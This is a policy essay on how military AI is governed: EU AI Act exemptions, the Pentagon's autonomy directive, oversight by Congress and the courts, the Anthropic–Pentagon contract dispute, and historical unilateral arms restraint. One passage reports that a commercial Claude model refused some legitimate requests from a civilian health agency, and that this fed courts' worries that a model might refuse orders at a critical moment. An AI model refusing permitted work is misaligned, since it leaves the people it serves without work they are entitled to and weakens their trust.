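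Secrecy is a stronger reason for special treatment. Providers have to register most high-risk systems in an EU database, and an enemy could learn from a targeting system's entry what the system can recognise. Cheverton warns that even registering the civilian models behind military tools could be dangerous if hostile states gained access to the register. But secrecy does not require a complete exemption. The AI Act already lets police forces register some systems out of public view, and legislators could have required military systems to pass tests whose results stayed classified.

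The legislators' preferred alternative, international humanitarian law, requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids attacks that would harm civilians excessively compared with the expected military gain. Its basic rules bind every state, so a country that obeys them accepts no limit that its rivals can legally ignore. This partly answers the complaint that restricting AI unilaterally amounts to disarmament.

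Humanitarian law, however, offers little protection to someone whose messages an intelligence agency searches in peacetime. Constantino and van der Linden also point out that courts usually enforce it years after a war, if at all, and that AI makes it harder to determine who was responsible. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a regulator can act against an unsafe product before it hurts anyone.

### How far governments can stretch the exemption

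EU countries have no common definition of national security. The Court of Justice has described it as protecting the state's essential functions from activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism. But EU law describes public security, which is not exempt, in much the same way. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou explains in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the Court separates the two by how serious and immediate a threat is. A threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, while public security involves a general and permanent risk of trouble.

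Companies and police forces will find this hard to apply. Suppose a government installs face recognition at a railway station because it has intelligence about a planned attack on an upcoming summit. The summit passes safely, but the cameras stay on in case of later trouble. At some point the purpose changes from national to public security and the Act begins to apply, but nobody can say exactly when. A company that sold the cameras two years earlier could not have known which rules its customer would have to follow.

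Rights groups fear that governments will use this uncertainty to exempt border control and ordinary policing. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act* finds few direct statements in the Commission's guidelines, but one is that the Act covers Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies. National governments can still claim a national security purpose for their own police and border guards. Vogiatzoglou considers the Pegasus spyware scandal a bad precedent because governments invoked national security broadly to avoid EU oversight.

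Vogiatzoglou thinks the AI Act's national security exemption conflicts with *La Quadrature du Net* in its treatment of private contractors. In that judgment, the Court limited the national security exception to purely governmental activity, so EU law applies when a state places duties on private companies in a field that EU law covers. The AI Act exempts an activity whether the state or a company carries it out. She thinks the Court's case law takes precedence, so a future ruling could bring many contractors under the Act.

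That outcome is possible but far from certain. The Court was interpreting an older privacy directive with a differently worded exclusion, and the legislators who wrote the AI Act expressly mentioned private entities. The judges would have to decide whether their earlier ruling rested on the treaty, which legislators cannot override, or on the directive's wording. They would probably find it easier to narrow the exemption for a company that analyses Europeans' phone records than for one that maintains a tank's aiming software.

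The Court has been strict about a related exemption for the arms trade, in Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. According to the Council of the EU's summary of the case law, in the preamble to a firearms regulation, a country that wants to depart from the treaty must show that it needs to do so to protect its essential security interests. If judges applied the same test to the AI Act, a government would have to justify claiming an exemption. Regulators have given courts little occasion to consider this. A year after the Act's prohibitions took effect, no authority had announced any action to enforce them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

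Data protection law may fill part of the gap. It also exempts national security, but Vogiatzoglou argues that the Court's case law limits that exemption too, so the law still applies when a security agency uses personal data that a private company collected. On her account, AI falls outside data protection law only if it uses no personal data or only data about people outside the EU. The law would therefore cover a drone model trained on a contractor's footage of German streets, but might not cover one trained only on footage of a foreign battlefield.

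Companies that build military AI often have civilian customers too. Besliu gives the example of Indra, a Spanish company that leads a €13.5 million EU-funded project to automate the handling of cyber incidents on military networks and also sells a system called IndraMind for both defence operations and civilian infrastructure. The German company Hensoldt, which is involved in another EU-funded military AI project, makes mission computers that can connect military sensors to civilian aircraft. Hensoldt says it has not deployed either for civilian purposes. Besliu found no evidence that either company had broken the rules, but neither explained what controls keep data and tools from passing between its military and civilian work.

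Csernatoni worries more about civilian AI moving into military use than the reverse. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024. When a European army adopts a civilian model, the AI Act doesn't require anyone to check whether tests designed for office work are adequate for combat.

Vogiatzoglou expects commercial pressure to limit the use of the exemption. A company that wants to sell to both police and intelligence agencies must either make one product that complies with the Act or pay for two versions. Since intelligence agencies often lack the money to develop AI themselves, she thinks systems made only for national security may not be profitable. This is plausible for a small country's intelligence service but less convincing for a large army, which may be able to pay for its own version and is likely to want one that its enemies cannot buy.

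### Why an exemption does not insulate an army

Cheverton argues that defence officials rely too much on these exemptions, since armies buy much of their AI from companies that must follow civilian laws. PrimerAI, which sponsored her paper, sells AI to defence and intelligence agencies and could gain if they took a larger part in writing civilian rules. She identifies three ways such rules could affect these agencies.

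Civilian rules can change what companies offer. If a law restricts AI in policing, companies have fewer customers for tools that intelligence agencies also want. Suppose a video search tool costs €24 million to develop, and ten police forces and two intelligence agencies split the cost equally, paying €2 million each. If a new law stops the police from using the tool but exempts the intelligence agencies, the two agencies have to pay €12 million each or do without it. Privacy and copyright rules could also leave developers with less training data, and competition law could break up a major supplier.

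Courts can also interpret civilian law in ways that affect the armed forces. Cheverton thinks this is unlikely in combat, where the law of war applies. But judges might restrict AI in domestic counterterrorism, or hold a defence ministry liable for harm caused by software at one of its offices.

Finally, civilian rules can add cost and risk to military AI. A supplier that pays for civilian compliance may pass some of the expense on to military customers, and rules on moving data across borders could make it harder for allies to develop systems together. Cheverton shows that civilian rules can affect exempt military work, but she does not estimate the size of any of these effects or give a case in which an army lost a tool it needed. Her paper therefore does not establish that the effects are large enough to weaken an army.

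She wants defence officials to adopt civilian technical standards and testing tools where possible, rather than oppose civilian regulation, because this would save money and help military and civilian systems work together. For example, a military drone that shares airspace with airliners benefits from meeting a safety standard equivalent to theirs. The exemption is of little value to the military where a standard suits both groups of users.

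## Who can make a defence establishment follow AI rules

Armed forces that are exempt from national AI laws still have their own AI rules, but these restrain them only if someone can inspect their work, penalise breaches or stop a project. In the United States, which has the fullest public record, that could be a senior Pentagon official, the department's test office, Congress, a court or a company that supplies the technology.

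### The Pentagon's rule for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued its main rule on autonomous weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It allows such weapons but requires realistic testing, a legal review and designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify what level is appropriate.

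Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Before approving fielding, the officials must verify that the weapon has been tested under realistic conditions and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended.

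Whether a weapon needs this review depends mostly on who picks the target:

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that an operator sends against one particular column of tanks | No | The operator has chosen the target |
| A drone that searches an area for any tank of a certain model | Yes | A type of tank is too broad to count as the operator's choice |
| A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while a sailor supervises it | No | The directive exempts supervised defence of crewed ships against objects |
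| The same gun, if it is also meant to fire at people | Yes | The exemption covers only objects |
| Software that ranks possible targets for an analyst | No | A person still decides what to attack |
| A program that attacks enemy computers by itself | No | The directive doesn't cover cyber operations |

Much of the AI that American analysts use to find targets therefore needs no senior approval. The armed service that develops a weapon is responsible for submitting it for review, and a Pentagon working group advises on doubtful cases if asked. The directive gives no one outside the department a role in the decision.

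The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of any official who conducts it. The waiver doesn't remove the duties to test the weapon and obey the law of war. But the directive sets no time limit on a waiver, and Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the policy's significant loopholes.

Outsiders have little evidence of how the review works in practice. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Perhaps no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or the Pentagon had waived the review for those that did. Developers may also have kept an operator in charge of choosing targets to avoid the review, in which case the rule was working. The Congressional Research Service says the United States is not known to have lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory, but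 adds that some military leaders think rivals may compel the country to develop them.

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 made Directive 3000.09 easier to set aside. The board he created can waive any requirement not imposed by statute, which includes the directive's requirements. On paper, the board could excuse a weapon from senior review, or even from some of the testing, without anyone having to find an urgent military need. According to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026), the strategy directs officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". In June President Trump went further and told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

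### The office that tests weapons

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it doubted that the armed services would judge their own weapons harshly enough. The director works inside the Pentagon but also reports to Congress. A major weapon can't go into full production until the director has reported on how it performed in realistic tests. The director has no veto, so the Pentagon can still buy a weapon that did badly. But it can't easily hide the result from the congressional committees that fund the weapon.

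Under Directive 3000.09, the office sets standards for testing autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, approves the test plans of the largest programmes and directs further testing when developers change a fielded weapon's software. AI adds to this work because developers can update a model far more often than they can redesign a missile.

The office has lost much of its capacity to do it. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46, saying that a review had found redundant work. The Pentagon's next budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The services also test weapons themselves, so the number of tests may not fall, but more of the results will come from organisations that want the weapon.

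### What Congress can require

Congress can put rules in statute, where Hegseth's board can't waive them, and it can refuse to fund a weapon. It usually sets rules for the Pentagon in the annual defence authorisation act and provides or withholds money in separate appropriations acts. The authorisation act that became law in December 2025 gave Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including the Pentagon's legal analysis of them. It also told the Pentagon to create a framework for assessing its major AI systems, covering testing procedures and compliance with ethical principles. Kraus warns that the framework may be less cautious than the statute suggests, because the officials who will implement it prefer to take more risk. The same act set up an alternative route for testing new software, meant to make testing more agile.

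In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a much more detailed set of rules in its draft of the next defence act. As Liang describes them, they would:

- put the directive's review process into law;
- require human supervisors to have a way to intervene or end an attack;
- require records of how a system selected its targets;
- create a register of failures and near misses;
- forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

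The text follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Politicians of both parties have therefore supported limits on military AI despite rivalry with China. But the committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was not trying to slow the department down.

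The draft would help outsiders check what the Pentagon does. A record of target selection would let an investigator see whether an operator had time to question the machine's choice, and a register of near misses would show whether the same fault recurred. But the draft makes the test office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as intended, just as the Pentagon proposes to cut most of that office's funding.

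None of these provisions binds the Pentagon unless both houses agree on a text and it becomes law. The House committee's version would only require the Pentagon to update its own policy with many of the same issues in mind, and would let it settle the details. Liang thought the Senate's rules faced "an uncertain path".

Congress also depends on the Pentagon for information. Its members can read classified reports and question generals in closed session, but they have to know which programme to ask about, and they need a majority that wants to ask.

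### Why few people can take an army to court

An American court hears a case only from someone who can show a concrete injury, and secrecy often makes that impossible. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a surveillance law because they believed the government was intercepting their calls to people abroad. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the challengers couldn't prove that their calls were certain to be intercepted soon. Someone who suspected that military AI had wrongly flagged their messages would face the same problem, since the evidence would be on a classified network.

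A person with an obvious injury may still lose a lawsuit for lack of evidence. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), three widows sued over the crash of an Air Force bomber that had been testing secret equipment. The government refused to hand over the accident report, citing military secrecy, and the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The report, made public about half a century later, described poor maintenance and gave no details of the secret equipment. If an AI weapon killed someone by mistake, the government could withhold the model's test results on the same grounds.

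A company that loses its government business is better placed to sue, because it knows what happened and has the correspondence to prove it. As a result, the fullest public account of how the Pentagon deals with limits on military AI comes from a supplier's lawsuits.

### Anthropic's two limits

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the dispute from emails, contracts and sworn statements. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude model in 2024. The version for national security customers had fewer restrictions than the commercial one, and Anthropic allowed them to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret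 clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In his strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so the Pentagon could no longer accept Anthropic's terms without breaking its own policy.

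#### Each side's case

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He objected to mass surveillance partly on legal grounds, arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy some personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A team of analysts could read only a small part of it, but a model might use it to assemble profiles of millions of people. Amodei also said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier.

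The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say over lawful operations. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. An officer under missile attack would hardly have time for such a call. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier reserving control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether its product will work when soldiers need it.

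That uncertainty could come from the contract or from the model. The contract could not have stopped an operation, because Anthropic had no technical means to enforce its terms and couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. But a model trained to refuse some requests could stop one by refusing at the wrong moment. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon already tests each model before putting it into use, and it can look for such refusals then.

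#### From ultimatum to ban

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would let the Pentagon exclude it from contracts. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over companies essential to national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

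The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. On 5 March the Pentagon told its branches to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

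The two sides were still negotiating when Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March that it was a national security risk. That day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Other suppliers soon took Anthropic's place. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Michael presented the Pentagon's May agreements with eight companies as an answer to Anthropic and said the companies supported the use of their services "for all lawful use cases". OpenAI says it kept a limit on autonomous weapons. Amodei had dismissed its safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal message that later leaked, but he was writing about a competitor that had just won business from his company. Outsiders can't see how the safeguards work on classified networks.

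#### The June memorandum

In early June Trump signed a memorandum on AI for national security agencies. It imposes duties such as "rigorous" testing of AI systems, but also requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Klare (2026) reports in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that the memorandum lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against administration policy. He reads this as an attempt to prevent another dispute like the one with Anthropic.

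The memorandum also bans the use of AI for "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance of Americans. This does little to answer Amodei's objection that some harmful surveillance may be lawful. A president can also replace a memorandum simply by signing another.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two statutes, so the company had to challenge the designations in separate courts (Anthropic, 2026). Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company in August. A month later, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

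| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct can create a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is bad intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Steps the Pentagon skipped | Serious enough to make the designation unlawful | Harmless |
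| Result | Designation unlawful, permanent injunction | Designation stands |

Lin noted that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could secretly control Claude after delivery. She also thought the government's conduct contradicted its stated fears. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential only days before he declared it a danger, and officials were still discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

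The D.C. Circuit's majority considered the same events and found it reasonable to fear that the model might not carry out instructions in battle. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on the refused requests at the health agency and on evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Lin's record is less clear about that operation. It shows that an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about it, and that Amodei then told the Pentagon he had no objection. The dissenting judge thought the second statute also required bad intent.

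The judges were also reluctant to interfere with a military decision. The D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the designation, weighing financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A court that defers this much to the Pentagon over a contract would probably defer at least as much over a weapon.

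In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, and the case was still open late that month. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, but Lin's injunction blocks the broader measures.

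### Company limits as a substitute for law

Even a complete victory in court would not make the Pentagon accept Anthropic's limits, because the lawsuits are about whether the Pentagon may punish a company for refusing its terms. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier. Anthropic's own lawyer made a similar argument to the D.C. Circuit, saying that the government can decline to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

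A supplier's limits also constrain the Pentagon only if competitors set similar ones. If every capable developer refused to support lethal autonomous weapons, the Pentagon would have to negotiate or build its own model. Once one developer agrees, the others can lose the Pentagon's business by refusing, without preventing the use they object to. Rival states face much the same problem when one restrains itself alone.

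The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it riskier for a supplier to insist on restricting how the military uses its product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) explains that the government may now be able to treat an American supplier's restrictions on use as a supply-chain risk, even if the supplier means no harm. A company that once risked losing a single contract now also risks exclusion from the work of every military contractor that uses its product. Anthropic told the court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

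A statute would avoid these problems because it would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from. It would also work under the "any lawful use" clause that Hegseth demanded, since that clause does not permit uses the law forbids. If Congress banned a kind of surveillance, the ban would apply to every supplier's model at once. Under the clause, Congress is responsible for setting the limits that Anthropic sought in its contract.

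Elected politicians are also better entitled than companies to draw these lines. A company can relax its rules whenever its commercial interests change, and OpenAI removed its general ban on military use in 2024. But a company may notice a danger years before legislators do. The Pentagon got what it wanted elsewhere after Anthropic refused, but the refusal drew public attention to the question, and several senators introduced bills on military AI within months.

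### How outsiders came to regulate nuclear weapons factories

The agency that made American nuclear weapons, from 1977 the Department of Energy, once policed itself too. The Atomic Energy Act made it responsible for safety at its own plants. In 1976 Congress passed the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, which regulates hazardous waste, but the department maintained that the law did not cover the weapons plants.

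In 1983 the department disclosed that its Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had lost about two million pounds of mercury, some of it into a creek that runs through the town. Environmental groups sued, and in 1984 a federal judge ruled that the waste law did apply to the plant. In June 1989 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for bombs. Rockwell, which ran the plant, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million.

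States still couldn't fine the department itself. Ohio tried to over a uranium plant at Fernald, but in April 1992 the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly waived the federal government's immunity from such penalties. Congress waived that immunity six months later in the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which let states fine federal agencies for breaking hazardous waste law and let the Environmental Protection Agency order them to comply. The act also gave the Department of Energy three years to plan what to do with waste that was both radioactive and toxic.

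It had taken 16 years from the waste law to reach this point, with help from several conditions that may not hold for military AI. The pollution spread beyond the fence, so state officials could find it in a creek without entering a secret building. The victims were voters who lived nearby. Civilian regulators already knew how to measure mercury and had a law to enforce. The Soviet Union had also collapsed in December 1991, so Congress had less reason to fear that inspections would help an enemy.

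Harm from an AI targeting system usually happens abroad, and outsiders may not know that AI was involved. No American regulator has decades of experience testing military models. The rivalry with China is also growing.

The comparison is more encouraging about secrecy, because the 1992 act let environmental inspectors regulate the waste while the bomb designs stayed secret. It gave them no control over how many bombs the country built or where it aimed them. An outside inspector of military AI could likewise check whether an army had tested a model, kept records and corrected known faults, without choosing the army's targets.

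A president can still exempt a federal site from the hazardous waste law for a year at a time if he finds that this is in the country's paramount interest. Workers at a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake in Nevada sued in 1994, saying that toxic waste burned in open pits had made them ill. Cleared inspectors from the Environmental Protection Agency examined the base, but President Bill Clinton exempted it from disclosing classified information, so the workers could not see what the inspectors found. In *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the workers' case against the Air Force because the case could not proceed without revealing state secrets.

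### China and Britain

No body outside the Communist Party's control can inspect or penalise China's armed forces. The People's Liberation Army and its auditors, disciplinary inspectors and courts all answer to the Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. China's 2021 Data Security Law leaves rules on military data to the commission. China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09, although it has told the United Nations that it supports human control over AI weapons.

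The Party can punish officers when it wants to. Li Shangfu, who had run the department that buys the army's equipment, lost his post as defence minister in 2023, and the Party expelled him for corruption the following year. Xi is therefore better able than most leaders to enforce a limit on military AI, if he chose one. But nobody could make him keep it, and a foreign government would struggle to tell whether he had.

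Britain's Ministry of Defence is more open about its rules. In November 2024 it published a policy that requires its branches to manage an AI system's risks throughout the system's life and to put senior officers in charge of this. The ministry enforces the policy itself. Parliamentary committees can question ministers about it, but they can't inspect a weapon or order its withdrawal.

Outside regulators have limited power over Britain's Ministry of Defence, even in routine matters of safety. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces workplace safety law, can't prosecute the ministry because it is part of the Crown. After three reservists died from the effects of a special forces selection march in Wales in 2013, the regulator issued a Crown Censure, a formal statement that it had enough evidence to have prosecuted an employer outside the Crown.

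British law on surveillance is much stronger. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, judges working for an independent commissioner must approve the most intrusive warrants, and the commissioner's inspectors examine the intelligence agencies' secret records. In 2019, the domestic security service, MI5, reported problems with its data storage. The inspectors then confirmed serious failures to comply with the law, and in 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had acted unlawfully. Britain has no equivalent commissioner for AI that helps soldiers choose targets.

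## What happened when states restrained their own weapons

British law lets inspectors read MI5's records, but no law lets them inspect a rival's army, so a state that limits its own military AI can't be sure that others will do the same. States have taken that risk before with other weapons, and some disarmed alone. Their experience is a good test of the claim that restricting AI alone is as dangerous as disarming alone.

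### The American renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, keeping only research on defences such as vaccines. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The United States had worked on biological weapons since 1943, and trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that a single aircraft could spread them across a very large area.

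Nixon didn't think he was giving up much by renouncing biological weapons. Jonathan Tucker's history of the decision, *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), describes officials who doubted the military value of weapons that act slowly and depend on the weather. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Scientists added that American research was showing poorer countries how to make a cheap substitute for a nuclear bomb. Nixon kept the weapons he wanted, including nerve gas for retaliation and the tear gas and herbicides American forces were using in Vietnam.

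The Soviet Union followed on paper by signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Until 1971, it had insisted on one treaty for both chemical and biological weapons. The convention, in force since March 1975, forbids countries to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. A country that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

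The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and drug factories that worked on weapons. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), estimate that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak.

An accident almost exposed the Soviet programme in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found this plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon's officials to give up the weapons. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, 14 years after the convention came into force, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's laboratories,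 defected to Britain. In 1992 Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the site on a single day.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the American renunciation was a trick. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited the old American sites and found no weapons work there. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued in 2000 that American intelligence had encouraged the mistake by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret programme. Soviet officials may also have found it convenient to believe in such a programme, since their budgets depended on that belief.

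The United States lost very little by giving up its biological weapons. The Soviet Union never used its own against Americans, who could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Americans were still in danger, because the United States stopped routine smallpox vaccination in 1972 while the Soviet Union, according to Alibek, kept tons of the virus for use in weapons. But an American stock of germs would not have protected anyone from smallpox, and Nixon's decision still allowed the vaccines and better intelligence that would have.

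Both sides of the AI debate can cite this case. A rival signed a treaty, broke it on an enormous scale and escaped detection for many years, as Dodge and Hochberg would expect. Yet the country that gave up the weapon unilaterally remained secure because it had kept a stronger one.

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range missiles, about 2,000 weapons in all. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for use in battle, from its ships and attack submarines. Bush took bombers off round-the-clock alert and cancelled several planned missiles. He asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps, but most of the American cuts did not depend on its answer.

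Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, answered eight days later with similar cuts and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. In January 1992, Bush and Boris Yeltsin, president of newly independent Russia, each announced further cuts. The treaty on long-range weapons that Bush and Gorbachev had signed in July 1991 took nine years to negotiate. The Soviet Union broke up within three months of Bush's speech, so a treaty negotiated at the normal pace would have come too late.

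Both leaders had reasons of their own. Gorbachev had good reason to bring his small warheads back under guard, whatever Bush did, because Soviet hardliners had attempted a coup in August and thousands of these warheads were scattered across republics that were about to become independent countries. Bush no longer had much use for the weapons he withdrew. The American artillery shells in Germany had a range of a few dozen kilometres, so after German reunification and the end of the Soviet alliance in eastern Europe, they could only have landed on friendly or neutral ground.

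Nobody could check the results, because the two governments made parallel announcements instead of signing a treaty, and there were no inspections of the warheads. Outside estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 weapons to nearly 22,000, so foreigners didn't know the starting number either. American officials have complained since the 2000s that Russia did not keep all its promises, particularly about its ground forces. They now put its tactical arsenal at between 1,000 and 2,000 weapons. Even using the lowest estimate for 1991 and the highest for today, the arsenal has shrunk by more than four-fifths, although Russia would have retired some of those warheads anyway because of their age.

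The United States kept thousands of long-range warheads and several hundred bombs in Europe. It also kept its submarine-launched nuclear cruise missiles in storage until the 2010s, so it could have redeployed them. A drawback appeared three decades later. The United States now has perhaps 200 tactical weapons, far fewer than Russia, and Congress is funding a new nuclear cruise missile to narrow the gap. The restraint made sense when the rival was collapsing and became less comfortable once it was hostile, but by then the United States had had thirty years to reconsider.

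### Anti-satellite tests and landmines

The American promise of April 2022 was much narrower. Vice President Kamala Harris said the United States would no longer destroy satellites in missile tests. Five months earlier, a Russian test had broken a satellite into more than 1,500 trackable pieces, any of which could wreck another spacecraft. Under the promise, the United States kept interceptors like the one that had shot down a failing American satellite in 2008, and it could still practise by firing at an empty point in space.

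More than 35 countries have made the same promise, and 155 voted for a UN resolution that called for it in December 2022. Most of them had never had an anti-satellite missile. Of the three other countries that have destroyed satellites with missiles, Russia and China voted against the resolution and India abstained. A breach would be easy to detect, because ground-based radars can track the debris. The United States therefore gave up almost nothing by making the promise, but few of the countries that mattered most joined it.

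The 1997 landmine treaty required a greater sacrifice from some of its members. More than 160 countries joined the treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, but Russia, China and the United States never did. Finland joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided that they might need mines to slow an attack. They gave notice of withdrawal in 2025, and by February 2026 all five had left. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed.

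These withdrawals fit the definition of a race to the bottom better than most of the AI cases. Five governments dropped a standard they would almost certainly have kept if Russia had behaved differently. Their earlier restraint hadn't persuaded Russia to give up mines, and now they had to buy new ones. They lost money and time, but nobody invaded them while they had no mines.

The treaty's exit clause helps explain why they left in peacetime. Withdrawal takes effect after six months, but a country at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine, already at war, announced in 2025 that it was suspending its membership, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. A limit that a state can't drop in an emergency gives its rivals more assurance, but it also gives the state a reason to leave before an emergency begins.

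### When restraint cost little

Governments choose which weapons to renounce, so these cases are not a fair sample. Nixon gave up germs and kept nerve gas, and Bush withdrew shells that his army no longer needed. A list of weapons that states gave up alone will contain few that they expected to need, and the cases therefore can't show that restraint is usually safe. They do suggest what makes it safe:

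- The state has another way to deter or defeat an attack.
- The rival has its own reason to hold back.
- Outsiders can see a breach, or a hidden breach would do little harm.
- The state can resume quickly if the restraint fails.

Bush's withdrawals met all four conditions, since any warheads Russia might have hidden could not have overcome the American deterrent. The United States had a strong substitute for the weapons Nixon gave up, but no rival had a reason to follow. Finland could not replace its mines quickly, and its rival did not want to give up its own mines.

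The table applies the same tests to four possible limits on military AI.

| Limit | Is there a substitute? | Would a rival have its own reason to follow? | Could outsiders see a breach? | Could the state resume quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the decision to launch nuclear weapons in human hands | Yes, the existing chain of command | Yes, a false alarm could destroy it too | No | Yes |
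| Testing targeting software before use | Yes, older systems stay in service | Yes, faulty weapons endanger its own troops | No | Yes |
| Giving up autonomous attack drones | Only in part | Not if it relies on them | Rarely | Only if research continues |
| Halting the training of the most advanced models | For now | Only if it fears losing control of them | In part | Yes, if it keeps its chips and engineers |

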